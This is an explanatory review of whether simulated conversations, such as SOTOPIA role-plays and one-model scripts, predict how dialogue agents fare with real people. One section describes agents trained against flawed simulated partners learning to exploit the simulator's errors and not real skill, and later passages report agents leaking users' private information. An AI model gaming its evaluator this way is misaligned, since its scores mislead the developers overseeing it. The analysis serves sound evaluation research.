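# Do Simulated Social Conversations Prepare Dialogue Agents for Real People?

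## How a simulated conversation is run, and what it means for its result to hold with people

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, such as a customer-service assistant or a general chatbot. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce the text that comes next. Testing or training a dialogue agent requires a second speaker. Developers can recruit people for that role or instruct another language model to play it. Here, the *agent* is the model being trained or tested, and the *partner* is whoever it talks to, which may be a copy of itself, another model or a person. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the customer or user of an AI assistant.

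The most obvious reason to simulate conversations is cost. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call experiments with live users prohibitively expensive. They also warn that live tests expose people to an agent that nobody has yet checked. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give much the same reasons for simulating during training, where scale matters even more. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out replies and shifts towards those that earn high scores, needs fresh conversations at every step. Simulation also lets developers stage rare situations on demand, such as a traveller who wants to book a flight but has forgotten their passport number. Recorded conversations seldom contain such cases, and they cannot show how the traveller would have answered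 a different agent.

Testing with people is expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to take the simulated customer's place in τ-bench, a customer-service test with 165 tasks. Scoring costs money too. For one set of role-played conversations, two human raters each spent 10 to 15 minutes on each conversation at $12.40 an hour, or roughly $4 to $6 for each one scored. Developers therefore often use a language model, called the *judge*, for the scoring as well.

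### One episode: the sale of a chair

Those rating costs are for conversations in *SOTOPIA*, an environment of role-played social scenarios that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to measure social skill in language models. One complete conversation, called an *episode*, has a scenario, two characters and a goal for each character.

In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested. Both speakers know this. The buyer is also given the goal of buying the chair for $80, and the seller is given the goal of selling it for $90, but neither sees the other's target price. This difference in what the speakers know is called *information asymmetry*.

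Each speaker also receives a character with a name, age, occupation, personality traits, values, a decision-making style and a secret. How much the speakers see of each other's profiles depends on their relationship. Strangers see nothing. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and some public information. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secrets.

The two then take turns. At each turn the software gives the model whose turn it is the scenario, its own character and goal, and the conversation so far. The model returns one action: it can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one side leaves or after 20 turns, a limit that the designers chose because people could normally finish the tasks within it. Each speaker therefore gets at most ten turns. (This arrangement, with two model instances that each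 see only their own private information, is AGENTS mode; in SCRIPT mode, one model that knows both sides' goals and secrets writes the whole conversation.)

Suppose the buyer opens at $65, the seller answers with $95, and they settle on $85. Both miss their targets by $5, and no price could have met both because the buyer's target is $10 below the seller's. The judge then reads the conversation and gives each side a *goal score*, a whole number from 0 to 10 for how far that side achieved its private goal. The instructions define 0 as minimal achievement and 10 as complete achievement, but they don't specify what score an $85 deal should get, so the result depends partly on the judge.

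The goal score is one of seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered |
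| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money or other material gained or lost |

Two of the scales have no positive scores because the designers treat keeping secrets and obeying rules as a baseline. Every scale spans ten points, so the average of all seven does too.

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. The designers drew five suitable pairs of characters for each scenario, making 450 tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the characters and scenarios, in part from existing collections of social situations and bargaining problems. The designers checked the scenarios by hand and threw out a tenth of them. A subset called SOTOPIA-hard contains the tasks on which models do worst or least reliably. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the environment has only five kinds of relationship and that the original study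 covers no groups or interruptions. Goals also stay fixed for the whole episode, while people's goals often change during a conversation.

### Level, ranking and transfer

*External validity* is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds for other people, partners, tasks and settings. Research on simulated users often uses the term more narrowly. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), for instance, it means how closely the ratings and opinions of simulated users match those of the people they simulate. The wider sense suits dialogue agents better, because a deployed agent encounters new tasks and new standards of success as well as new partners. Even so, "the result holds with people" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

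A claim about *level* is that one agent's score with simulated partners is close to the score it would get with people. If it scores 7.6 in simulation, it would also score about 7.6 with people. A company that wants to use simulation to predict how many callers will have their problems solved needs this claim to be true. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) uses the term miscalibration for cases where the claim fails and simulated results do not reliably predict outcomes with real users.

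A claim about *ranking* concerns the order of two or more agents, which is all a developer needs to choose between them. The ranking can be right even when the levels are badly wrong, as when a simulated partner adds the same two points to every agent's score.

A simulation can also reproduce an agent's success rate with real people but fail to show that another agent is better, as in a worked example from Tennenholtz and colleagues. An old shopping agent recommends a good item half the time and a poor one the other half. Real shoppers buy the good item 80% of the time and the poor one 20%, so the agent succeeds in 50% of its conversations. Developers then build a simulated shopper from the logs and condition each simulated conversation on a label for how a logged conversation ended. As a result, the simulated shopper buys 50% of the time whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always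 recommends the good item would sell to 80% of real shoppers, but in simulation it ties with the old one at 50%.

If every agent's simulated score is within G of its score with people, then any two agents whose simulated scores differ by more than 2G will rank in the same order with people. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) gives a matching bound for choosing an agent. The agent that scores best in simulation will score at most 2G below the truly best agent with people, because simulation can underrate the truly best agent by up to G and overrate the chosen one by up to G.

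*Transfer* means that the improvement in an agent's score from training in simulation persists with another partner or task. Suh and colleagues tested this with a *role-playing simulator*, an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a person. After training against this simulator, their assistant earned higher rewards from it. But when people compared the trained assistant with the version from before training, the trained one won 50.6% of the time, which is statistically no better than chance. Checking level or ranking on the starting models could not have revealed this, because the trained agent did not yet exist.

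### Where the gap comes from

All three claims compare scores under different conditions. Let V(agent; partner, tasks, judge) be an agent's average score when it talks to a given kind of partner on tasks from a given pool, scored by a given judge.

The formula includes the partner because scores depend on it. In the original SOTOPIA experiments, models did worse when they talked to a weaker model. In one episode, the two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4 asked, Meta's Llama 2 repeatedly failed to answer, and both failed the task. GPT-4's low score there is weak evidence of how it would do with a person who answers questions.

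A benchmark reports V(agent; simulated partner, benchmark tasks, model judge). What matters after release is V(agent; people, real tasks, human judgement). The difference between the two splits into parts if one condition changes at a time. The scores below are invented for illustration:

| Partner | Tasks | Judge | Score | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Benchmark | Model | 8.0 | |
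| People | Benchmark | Model | 7.0 | 1.0 (partner term) |
| People | Real | Model | 6.5 | 0.5 (task term) |
| People | Real | Human | 5.5 | 1.0 (judge term) |

The general version has the same shape. Keep the agent fixed, write P, T and J for the simulated partner, the benchmark tasks and the model judge, and write P′, T′ and J′ for their real counterparts. Then:

V(P, T, J) − V(P′, T′, J′) = [V(P, T, J) − V(P′, T, J)] + [V(P′, T, J) − V(P′, T′, J)] + [V(P′, T′, J) − V(P′, T′, J′)]

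The brackets are the partner, task and judge terms. Each middle value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the equation holds exactly without any assumptions.

The size of each term depends on the order of the swaps, but the total does not. If the model judge is lenient mainly towards the smooth prose of other models, the judge term will be larger when the partner is still simulated than after people have replaced it. Terms can also have opposite signs, so an easy partner and a harsh judge may cancel out and leave a reported score that is accurate only by chance. The score can then become inaccurate as soon as a developer replaces either one.

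In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues kept the same agent and scoring rule and replaced only the simulated customer with people, which isolates the partner term. They treat the "evaluative gap", which is roughly the judge term, separately. The design leaves the task term untested because the participants played customers from written instructions and weren't trying to change their own flights.

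### How large the partner term can be

With the agent, tasks and judge held fixed and scores ranging from 0 to R, the partner term has a mathematical upper bound. Tennenholtz and colleagues write the probability of a whole conversation as a product of factors, one for each partner or agent turn, where each factor is the probability of that turn given everything before it. Replacing the simulated partner with a person changes only the partner's factors.

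The derivation uses a measure of how differently two partners would reply at a given point in a conversation. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference, over all sets of possible replies, between the two partners' probabilities of giving a reply in the set. It is 0 if they give every reply with the same probability and 1 if they have no possible reply in common. If a seller would accept an offer with probability 0.50 in simulation and 0.48 in reality, and would otherwise refuse, the distance is 0.02.

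Now replace the partner one turn at a time:

1. Start with an episode in which every partner reply is simulated. Let a person supply the first reply and the simulator the rest, then let a person supply the first two, and continue until a person supplies them all. The partner term is the sum of the changes in average score along the way.
2. Compare two neighbours in this chain, which differ only at turn t. Before turn t a person has supplied the replies in both, so both reach the same histories with the same probabilities. After turn t the simulator supplies them in both, so any given reply at turn t leads to the same average final score.
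3. The neighbours can therefore differ only through the probabilities of the reply at turn t. Every final score lies between 0 and R, so shifting those probabilities by a distance d moves the average by at most R × d.
4. Average over the histories that can precede turn t, and add up the turns.

The result is:

size of the partner term ≤ R × (sum over the partner's turns of the expected total variation distance)

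A chair sale that runs to its limit has ten partner turns. If the simulated seller differs from real sellers by 0.02 on each turn, and R = 10, the gap is at most 10 × 10 × 0.02 = 2 points.

Two points is more than the 1.17-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original SOTOPIA results, where they averaged 7.62 and 6.45 on goal completion. For the bound to guarantee their order, the error for each agent would have to stay below 0.585, which means a distance of just under 0.006 per turn. A simulated partner that is right to within 2% at every turn is therefore not accurate enough for the bound to guarantee the ranking, though the ranking may well be correct.

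The bound is a form of the simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a version for tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count for less. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) gives one for agents that see only part of the situation and respond to the whole history, a setting closer to conversation.

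In practice the ceiling is often too high. At a distance of 0.2 per turn, the formula gives a maximum gap of 20 points on a 10-point scale. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess in the standard lemma to double counting. The sum keeps adding new errors even after the total probability of error has reached 1, although a conversation can go off course for the first time only once. If the distance is at most 0.2 after every possible history, the chance that all ten replies match can be kept to at least 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the gap is at most 8.9 points. At a distance of 0.02, the same correction only lowers the ceiling from 2 points to about 1.8.

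Differences in wording are a bigger problem than double counting. Two partners who both mean to offer $85 will seldom phrase it the same way, so the distance between them can be close to 1 when exact sentences are compared, which makes the bound useless. One can instead compare broader categories, such as whether the seller accepts, refuses or names a new price, but the bound then holds only if the agent and the judge respond the same way to every phrasing within a category. Dann and colleagues give a related example of a television showing static in the background of a scene. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every agent exactly the right score, because the static affects nothing that matters. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that the gap is large.

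### Why training seeks out the simulator's errors

The distances in the bound are averages over the histories that a particular agent produces. If the agent changes, the histories change, and so does the bound, even if the simulated partner stays the same.

Suppose a simulated seller gives in whenever the buyer has repeated the same offer three times, and real sellers do not. The simulated and real sellers differ completely in that situation, so the distance between them there is 1. If an untrained agent reaches it in one episode in a hundred, it contributes 0.01 to the expected distance, which at R = 10 adds at most 0.1 points to the gap. Training against this seller rewards repeating the offer, so the agent does it more often. Once the agent does it in every episode, the same flaw contributes 1 to the expected distance and can add up to 10 points to the gap.

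The simulated score equals the true score plus the simulator's error, and reinforcement learning pushes up the sum. An agent can raise it by bargaining better or by finding situations in which the simulated partner is too generous. The reward does not distinguish between the two. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a trained agent can learn to reach repeatedly. They regard such exploitation as inevitable with a strong enough optimiser. That seems too strong a claim for any single training run, since real skill also raises the simulated score, but the possibility of exploitation explains why average accuracy is poor protection.

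Suh and colleagues point out that role-playing simulators tend to produce predictable replies, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An agent that trains with such a simulator therefore trains on a narrow range of conversations and may learn habits that work only within that range.

Dann and colleagues propose building simulators with this in mind. They search for the agent whose simulated and true scores differ most, collect real data in the situations that agent reaches, correct the simulator there, and repeat. Their experiments cover continuous control tasks, and they leave language models to future work. In conversation, each round would require people to talk to the agent whose simulated score is least trustworthy, which would bring back the expense and risk that simulation was meant to avoid.

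## One model writing both sides compared with two models that keep secrets from each other

A developer can simulate a conversation by asking one model to write both sides in a single reply, which costs less than having two models take turns. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make about 1.5 million English dialogues this way. They had the model expand each entry in a database of social common sense into a story of two or three sentences, then write the conversation that went with it.

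Human judges compared 300 SODA dialogues with 300 from each of two human-written collections, and preferred SODA's on natural flow, consistency and nearly every other measure. The exception was how much each reply depended on earlier ones, where SODA had no significant lead over one of the collections. A chatbot trained on SODA also sounded more natural than several better-known chatbots.

Small talk involves few secrets, though. A chat between an athlete and her coach loses little if its writer knows what both are thinking. A negotiation is hard for the buyer because she doesn't know the seller's lowest price. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), including Hyunwoo Kim and Maarten Sap, who also worked on SODA, raised this objection in *Is this the real life?* They ran the same SOTOPIA scenarios with one model that wrote both sides and knew both speakers' goals, and with two models that could not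 see each other's goals. They concluded that conversations written by one model greatly overstate how well models do when each speaker has private information.

### What each model sees

In one of the study's examples, two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of five friends with their hobbies and employers, and only Jacob is on both lists.

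In SCRIPT mode, one model receives both profiles, both goals and both lists, and writes up to 20 turns in the third person. In AGENTS mode, one instance of the model plays Donovan and another plays Benjamin. Donovan's instance receives his goal and his list, but the entry for Benjamin's goal reads "Unknown". MINDREADERS mode also has two instances taking turns, but each receives the other character's goal, list and secrets.

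MINDREADERS mode is useful because SCRIPT differs from AGENTS in two ways at once: the information is shared, and a single author writes both parts. The extra mode splits the difference:

SCRIPT − AGENTS = (MINDREADERS − AGENTS) + (SCRIPT − MINDREADERS)

The difference in results between MINDREADERS and AGENTS is the effect of shared information. Any difference between SCRIPT and MINDREADERS comes from having one model write both sides and from anything else that changes with it.

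The rule for leaving the conversation also differs between modes. The AGENTS and MINDREADERS prompts list reasons to walk out, including discomfort, boredom and lost patience. The SCRIPT prompt only explains how to write that a character has left. The MINDREADERS prompt also still includes a note that only Donovan can see his goal, which is false in that mode and might discourage the models from using what they see.

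Zhou and colleagues say that each model in the AGENTS mode receives only its own character's information, but the example prompt in their appendix also includes the biography of the other character, Benjamin, and his secret, which is that he descends from an oil tycoon and rejects the family fortune. If they ran the prompt as printed, each model could see the other character's secret but not its goal. This probably matters little for the results, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with characters who had only names.

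### How much of the advantage comes from shared information

The study tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. For each model and mode, the researchers ran one episode of each of SOTOPIA's 450 tasks. GPT-4 scored them all, so the results depend on how far one can trust a model as judge. The average goal scores were:

| Model and characters | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT | Share of the SCRIPT–AGENTS gap due to shared information |
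|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, full profiles | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 | 34% |
| GPT-3.5, names only | 6.94 | 7.64 | 8.44 | 47% |
| Mixtral, full profiles | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 | 89% |
| Mixtral, names only | 7.34 | 8.03 | 8.48 | 61% |

The last column shows the split described above. With full profiles, for example, shared information accounts for 0.50 points of GPT-3.5's total gap of 1.49.

Scripts scored highest in every row, 0.9 to 1.5 points above AGENTS mode. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information asymmetry. That explanation mostly holds for Mixtral, but for GPT-3.5 at least half of the gap remains when both instances can see everything. The other six SOTOPIA dimensions showed no consistent pattern across the modes.

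The researchers then looked separately at the mutual-friend task, in which both characters want the same thing, and at bargaining scenarios based on listings from Craigslist, a classified-ads website. In the mutual-friend task, MINDREADERS scored about as well as SCRIPT, and both did much better than AGENTS. Shared information therefore accounts for the scripts' advantage in that task. Anyone who can see both lists can find the mutual friend without having the conversation.

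In bargaining, MINDREADERS did significantly worse than SCRIPT. Knowing the seller's target price does not make the buyer want to pay it, and may even make a deal less likely. In the chair sale from the previous section, two mind readers would see at once that they can't both succeed, and both are allowed to leave. A scriptwriter has no stake in the price, so it can write that they meet in the middle.

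The appendix gives GPT-3.5's scores for the two tasks, but the cells of the table seem to be in the wrong places. As printed, they contradict the text. They fit it if one reads them in sequence, with the mutual-friend scores first:

| Task | AGENTS | AGENTS after training on scripts | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual friend | 5.86 | 6.00 | 9.78 |
| Craigslist bargaining | 2.73 | 7.60 | 7.75 |

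The scores for financial benefit support this order. Under it, they are close to zero for the mutual-friend task, where no money changes hands, and above 2 for the bargaining episodes with high goal scores. The printed order would give a financial score of 2.61 to strangers comparing lists of friends.

### The scripts also sounded more natural

In another of the study's examples, Naomi and Lena are friends on a road trip. Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants to swap, but Lena wants to rest. In AGENTS mode, they exchange long, polite paragraphs, acknowledging each other's feelings and repeating what was just said. In the script, Naomi yawns, Lena notices, and they soon talk about finding a place to stop.

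Nine graduate students read pairs of episodes, one from each mode, and chose the episode that sounded more like two people in that situation. They preferred the scripts by a wide margin. GPT-4's ratings did not show this difference; GPT-3.5's episodes averaged 9.35 out of 10 for believability in both modes.

A likely cause of the stiffness is that a chat model answering one turn at a time writes like a helpful assistant. Asking for short, casual replies fixed this for GPT-4 in nearly all cases but did not work reliably for other models. Hidden information is probably not the cause, because Zhou and colleagues report that MINDREADERS episodes, in which GPT-3.5 averaged almost 28 words a turn, read much like AGENTS episodes.

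The researchers gathered only 30 judgements for each comparison. That is enough to detect a large difference, but if the measured win rate were 50%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The small sample matters more for the next experiment, where the researchers found that a difference had disappeared.

### Training a model on scripts

If scripts are better conversations, learning from them might help a model converse better. To test this, Zhou and colleagues wrote 269 new scenarios in the style of SOTOPIA, including more bargaining and more searches for mutual friends. Each scenario had five pairs of characters, for a possible total of 1,345 episodes. GPT-3.5 wrote the episodes in SCRIPT mode, and 1,252 were complete enough to use.

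The researchers then split every script into single turns and used them to *fine-tune* GPT-3.5, which means training the existing model further. Each example showed the model the scenario, the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far, and the model learned to produce the speaker's next line. The examples left out the other character's goal, so they had the same form as a turn in AGENTS mode. Finally, they put the fine-tuned model back into AGENTS mode.

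The average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, which closes about two thirds of the gap to SCRIPT. Turns shrank to about 15 words. Raters no longer significantly preferred the scripts (p = 0.07), but there were so few ratings that the test could have missed a moderate preference.

But the improvement was very uneven. The bargaining score rose from 2.73 to 7.60, while the mutual-friend score rose only from 5.86 to 6.00, even though the training data contained examples of both tasks.

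### Why the bargaining score rose

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether each bargaining episode ended in a deal. When one model wrote both sides as a script, 94% of episodes did, compared with 30% in the AGENTS setting, where two models kept secrets from each other. After fine-tuning, the AGENTS figure rose to 93%.

One can work out how much of the higher score these extra deals explain. Suppose that an episode with a deal earns D points on average and an episode without one earns N, whatever the mode. Then:

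- AGENTS: 0.30 × D + 0.70 × N = 2.73
- SCRIPT: 0.94 × D + 0.06 × N = 7.75

Solving gives an average score of D ≈ 8.2 with a deal and N ≈ 0.4 without one. A model that reaches a deal 93% of the time should then score 0.93 × 8.2 + 0.07 × 0.4, or about 7.7, and the fine-tuned model scored 7.60. If the reordered table is correct, the extra deals account for the entire improvement, so better bargaining is not needed to explain it.

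The average over both sides could hardly have shown better bargaining, because the same model played buyer and seller, and every dollar one side gained by haggling was lost by the other. That average goes up mainly when more episodes end in a deal, and the easiest way to get more deals is to give in sooner.

Zhou and colleagues therefore call the scripts overly agreeable. They had no human figure for comparison, but *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) provides one. In that paper, He, Chen and colleagues created the bargaining task these scenarios draw on. They paired online workers as buyers and sellers of real Craigslist items, gave the buyer a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price, and collected 6,682 conversations. When they later tested their bots, they also paired people with each other under the same conditions, and those pairs reached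 a deal 91% of the time.

The 94% deal rate is therefore close to what people do, and the 30% is the unusual figure. The tasks do differ. In the chair sale the seller, not just the buyer, has a private target, which makes agreement harder, and online workers may accept a poor price for a bicycle that isn't theirs to finish the job. Still, the AGENTS models walked away far more often than these people did, perhaps partly because their prompt listed reasons for leaving.

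The deal rate doesn't measure how well anyone bargained. He and colleagues also measured the price, on a scale where 1 means the bot got its target and 0 means the price fell halfway between the two sides' targets. Two of their bots each reached a deal with people 75% of the time, but one averaged −0.32, giving away more than half of the difference between the targets, while the other averaged +0.23. A similar test for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 would need a partner that stays the same before and after training, and a record of the final prices. Without that test, the safest description is that the model learned to agree to deals about as often as people do, and a person who held out for a better price might beat it very easily.

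### Why guessing the friend's name cannot transfer

For the mutual-friend task, the researchers measured how far into the conversation the shared friend's name first came up, with 0 as the start and 1 as the end. The average was 0.13 in scripts and 0.39 in AGENTS mode, or about the third and eighth turns of a 20-turn conversation. The measure is rough, because continuing to chat after the discovery lowers the figure, but the scripts also show the model using its knowledge of both characters' friends. In one, Donovan mentions that he is here to meet people and almost immediately asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, though he has four other friends he could have named.

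The names also came up early in MINDREADERS mode. Access to both lists is therefore enough to cause this kind of leak, even when each model writes only one side.

A model fine-tuned on such a script is given Donovan's list and the conversation so far, and is trained to produce a question about Jacob. Nothing in the example indicates why the question should be about Jacob and not Chris, Chester, Wendell or Demetrius, because the reason is on Benjamin's list. In another script the right name will be somewhere else on the speaker's list, so the best the model can learn is to name one of its own friends at random. With five friends, its first guess will be right 20% of the time, whereas the first guess in the scripts is almost always right. More scripts would not help, since they would all lack the same information.

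The fine-tuned model did just this. In Zhou and colleagues' example, it asks about Chris, describes him when Benjamin doesn't know who he is, then tries Demetrius and fails. The same reasoning explains why the scripts' style did carry over. Whether a line is short and casual depends on what the speaker can see, so a model can learn this style from the speaker's side alone.

People solve the task differently. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with longer lists of 5 to 12 friends and a five-minute limit. Participants tended to begin with whatever their friends had most in common. For Donovan, that is an employer, because four of his five friends work at Maxim Integrated. If he asks whether Benjamin knows anyone there, the answer is Jacob, and the task is over after one question.

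Pairs of people completed 9,041 of 11,157 such conversations, or 81%, and most failures happened because somebody left early. A high success rate in scripts is therefore not unrealistic in itself. But the scripts don't show how to find something out by asking, which is the part a trainee would need.

Models without this training did not show much skill at asking either. In the printed AGENTS example, Benjamin lists all five of his friends' names, which his goal in the prompt forbids, and the pair find Jacob.

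### Scripts that teach the agent to ask

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had already run into the same leak and tried to edit it out. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, they wanted to train agents that ask good questions, such as a travel agent who finds out what a customer enjoys before recommending anything. They had GPT-3.5 invent customers with different tastes and budgets and write whole conversations with them, some successful and some not.

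The imagined customers often stated their preferences before anyone had asked. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 revise each conversation so that the customer revealed them gradually, in response to questions. They then trained GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, with *offline reinforcement learning*. With this method, a model learns from a fixed set of conversations which replies tend to lead to success, instead of copying every reply.

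Twelve people then talked to the trained agent and to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to gather information first. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the trained agent at 4.2 on a teaching task, compared with 2.4 for GPT-3.5, and at 4.1 on the travel task, compared with 3.5. So scripted conversations can help train an agent to talk to people.

Style may again explain some of that preference. GPT-3.5 tended to open with a long questionnaire, and in a separate test with simulated customers its turns were nearly three times as long as the trained agent's. Simulated customers may also demand little of an agent. In that test, they were instructed not to reveal their preferences outright, but they answered questions so directly that GPT-3.5 eventually found the right activity in 82% of cases and the trained agent in 86%.

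The training method seems to matter as much as the editing. Hong and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate the same imagined conversations, which is closer to what the 2024 study did. People who read conversations with difficult customers rated their satisfaction at 1.9 for the imitating agent and 3.4 for the reinforcement-learning agent. The researchers played the customers and picked situations rare in the data, so the comparison favours the method that handles such situations better. Even so, the result suggests that the failure in the mutual-friend task came from copying leaky scripts and may not occur with every use of scripted data.

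Developers still use both approaches. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes two recent methods for training assistants that operate software. ToolACE-MT writes an entire conversation in one pass, then revises it to add complications. APIGen-MT drafts a task with its correct actions, then has a simulated user and an agent act it out in conversation.

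### Hiding information and telling a model to ignore it

A simpler fix would be to leave everything in the prompt and tell the model what each character doesn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests how well this works. In one scene, a character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but the prompt states that the character doesn't speak it.

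Every scene is paired with another that differs only in the hidden fact, such as a different object in a different place. Zhang takes the percentage of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact and subtracts the percentage that mention the paired scene's, so that lucky guesses cancel out. A result of 0 means no leak, and 100 means that every reply reveals the hidden fact.

Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the figure was 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them directly what the character could perceive, but they did not apply that answer when they spoke.

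Zhang also had the models write the character's line as the author of the scene, which resembles SCRIPT mode. They leaked 76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87 when they role-played the character on the same prompts. This agrees with the MINDREADERS result that whether the model can see the information matters, while changing its role makes little difference.

Newer commercial models do much better, which is the main reason to doubt that the 2024 figures still hold. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked in 1% of cases or fewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage was 26 points on the language scenes, but only 3 when it had more time to reason. Such models might well write scripts in which Donovan has to search for Jacob. But leakage can depend on details of formatting. When Zhang changed the layout and wording of a second set of prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rose from 0 to 21 points.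 Each scene also has just one hidden fact, while a model writing a script has to keep track of two people's goals over many turns.

Removing everything the character could not observe from the prompt was the only remedy that worked for every open-weight model. It cut the average leak from 61 points to zero, and the models still passed on what their characters were allowed to know. *Interplay* (2026) applies the same principle to simulated shoppers. Many such simulators are given the conversation's target item in advance, so *Interplay* trains separate customer and recommender models and gives the target to neither.

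Using separate models protects a secret only until one of them reveals it. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports that agents holding a user's private information disclose more of it as the conversation gets longer and when they prioritize finishing the task. Models can also reveal secrets indirectly. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to write a story without revealing a secret word, and one whose word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument of warm amber wood.

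Training can reduce at least the crude kind of leak. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) counts how often one character's lines in a generated dialogue between film characters contain a rare word from the other's biography. This happened in about 29% of dialogues from a model without special training, and in about 2% after training on conversations between strangers.

### Two models can keep secrets and still not respond to each other

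Hiding information makes a simulation more realistic in one respect, but it does not necessarily make the conversations more like human ones. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared generated counselling conversations with real ones between people in distress and trained peer supporters. In the real conversations, 67% of those seeking help ended in a positive mood. The figure was 61% when one model wrote both sides, and 20% when separate models played patient and counsellor. In 44% of the conversations between separate models, the patient's mood never changed between positive, neutral and negative.

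The same pattern appears in bargaining, where scripts come close to the human outcome and two separate models get stuck. The number of models is unlikely to be the only cause. The conversations written by one model were almost twice as long, which left more time to recover. In another collection, also made with separate models, 84% of conversations ended positively, apparently because they ran until someone said goodbye or offered encouragement.

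Gong and colleagues also measured whether the two speakers respond to each other. They calculated how much the counsellor's latest turn helps predict the patient's next level of distress, given the current level and how far the conversation has progressed. The result is zero if the counsellor's turn doesn't improve the prediction. In the real conversations, the emotion in the counsellor's turn provided only 0.019 bits of information. All eight generated collections they tested scored lower, whether one model or several had written them.

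A script can hide this problem well. The patient may cheer up just after a kind remark simply because the author planned both for that point. Two separate models can also seem to respond to each other if both follow the usual stages of a counselling session. Explicit instructions to make the speakers respond to each other barely helped GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which went from 0.001 to 0.002 bits when it wrote both sides. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, closed less than 15% of the gap to people. The emotion labels come from a language model, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference from the real conversations is large.

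An agent training on either kind of conversation therefore gets poor evidence about which of its replies would help a real person. In the real chats, distress dropped after 48% of counsellors' suggestions and 45% of their affirmations. In the conversations between separate models, it dropped after 41% of suggestions and 37% of affirmations.

### The simulation card

Zhou and colleagues ask researchers to state which mode they used, since readers often cannot tell. They had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to find out how it produced its conversations. An early version used something close to SCRIPT mode, and a later one had replaced it.

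They propose a standard form, the *simulation card*, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with new models. It asks for:

- the set-up, including whether one or several models wrote the conversation, what information each speaker lacked, how the agents were built, and whether people took part
- the intended use, such as training, testing or studying social behaviour
- the measures, which may cover resemblance to human conversation, success at goals, and respect for social norms and safety rules
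- ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations.

A completed card would have shown that one model with access to both sides wrote SODA's dialogues. It would not have settled the argument about bargaining, because the card has no field for how often people succeed at the same task or for the rules on leaving a conversation. Those rules may explain part of the difference between 30% and 94%.

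## What changes when a person takes one of the roles

Even when two models keep secrets from each other, a result may depend on both speakers being models. The most direct check is to replace one of them with a person. Zhou and colleagues did this in the original SOTOPIA study, on the 20 tasks of its SOTOPIA-hard subset. They gave each participant a character and a private goal, as they would a model, and collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people.

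Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. Some may have guessed, since GPT-4 wrote 45.5 words per turn on average and people wrote 16.8. Before answering, GPT-4 also habitually restated what the other speaker had just said, while people usually answered directly.

### People did better than GPT-4 in the same role

GPT-4, acting as judge, and human raters both gave each speaker a goal score:

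| Speaker | Partner | Goal score from the GPT-4 judge | Goal score from human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| Person | Person | 6.15 | 6.05 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | no number given | no number given |

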